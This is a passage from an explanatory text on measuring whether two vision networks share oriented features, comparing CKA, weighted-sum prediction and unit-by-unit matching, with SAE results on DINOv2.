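| Comparison with the first network's eight units | Eight units offset by half a step | Two units, cos 2θ and sin 2θ |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the most similar unit | 0.81 | 0.34 |
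| Variation explained by a weighted sum of all units | 98% | 64% |
| CKA | 0.998 | 0.91 |

Weighted sums separate the two cases better only when they predict the larger family from the smaller one. In the other direction, the eight units predict both waves almost perfectly.

Weighted sums can also miss differences between features. If a random rotation mixes the first network's eight units, each new unit has an irregular tuning curve. Yet CKA between the original and mixed units is exactly 1, and weighted sums of either set explain 100% of the variation in the other. Neither measure can therefore show that a network has oriented units. The difference can also affect the network's later computations if a nonlinear function follows.

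The untrained control that Dravid and colleagues used also favours matching individual units, since two random networks can both preserve the pixels but are unlikely to contain the same units. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses features that networks share only as subspaces.

Combining features does not always make a failed match succeed either. Li tried to replace a feature in one SAE with a weighted sum of features from another. In layer 6 of DINOv2, this increased the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. Among pairs whose directions agreed poorly, at most 11 passed in any of the three settings. But Li sampled features regardless of what they detect, and a random feature may not belong to a smooth family like the one in the example. Li also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that subspaces recurred between SAEs even though single features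 did not.

For oriented features, the two approaches work best together. Researchers can first measure tuning curves in each network to confirm that single units prefer particular angles and that the family covers the full range. They can then fit weighted sums of each family's units to predict the other family's responses, and test the predictions on stripe widths and photographs not used for fitting. This comparison could detect a shared family even if no unit in the convolutional network prefers exactly the same angle as a unit in the ViT. It would not show whether the network weights that build the two families rotate in the same way.
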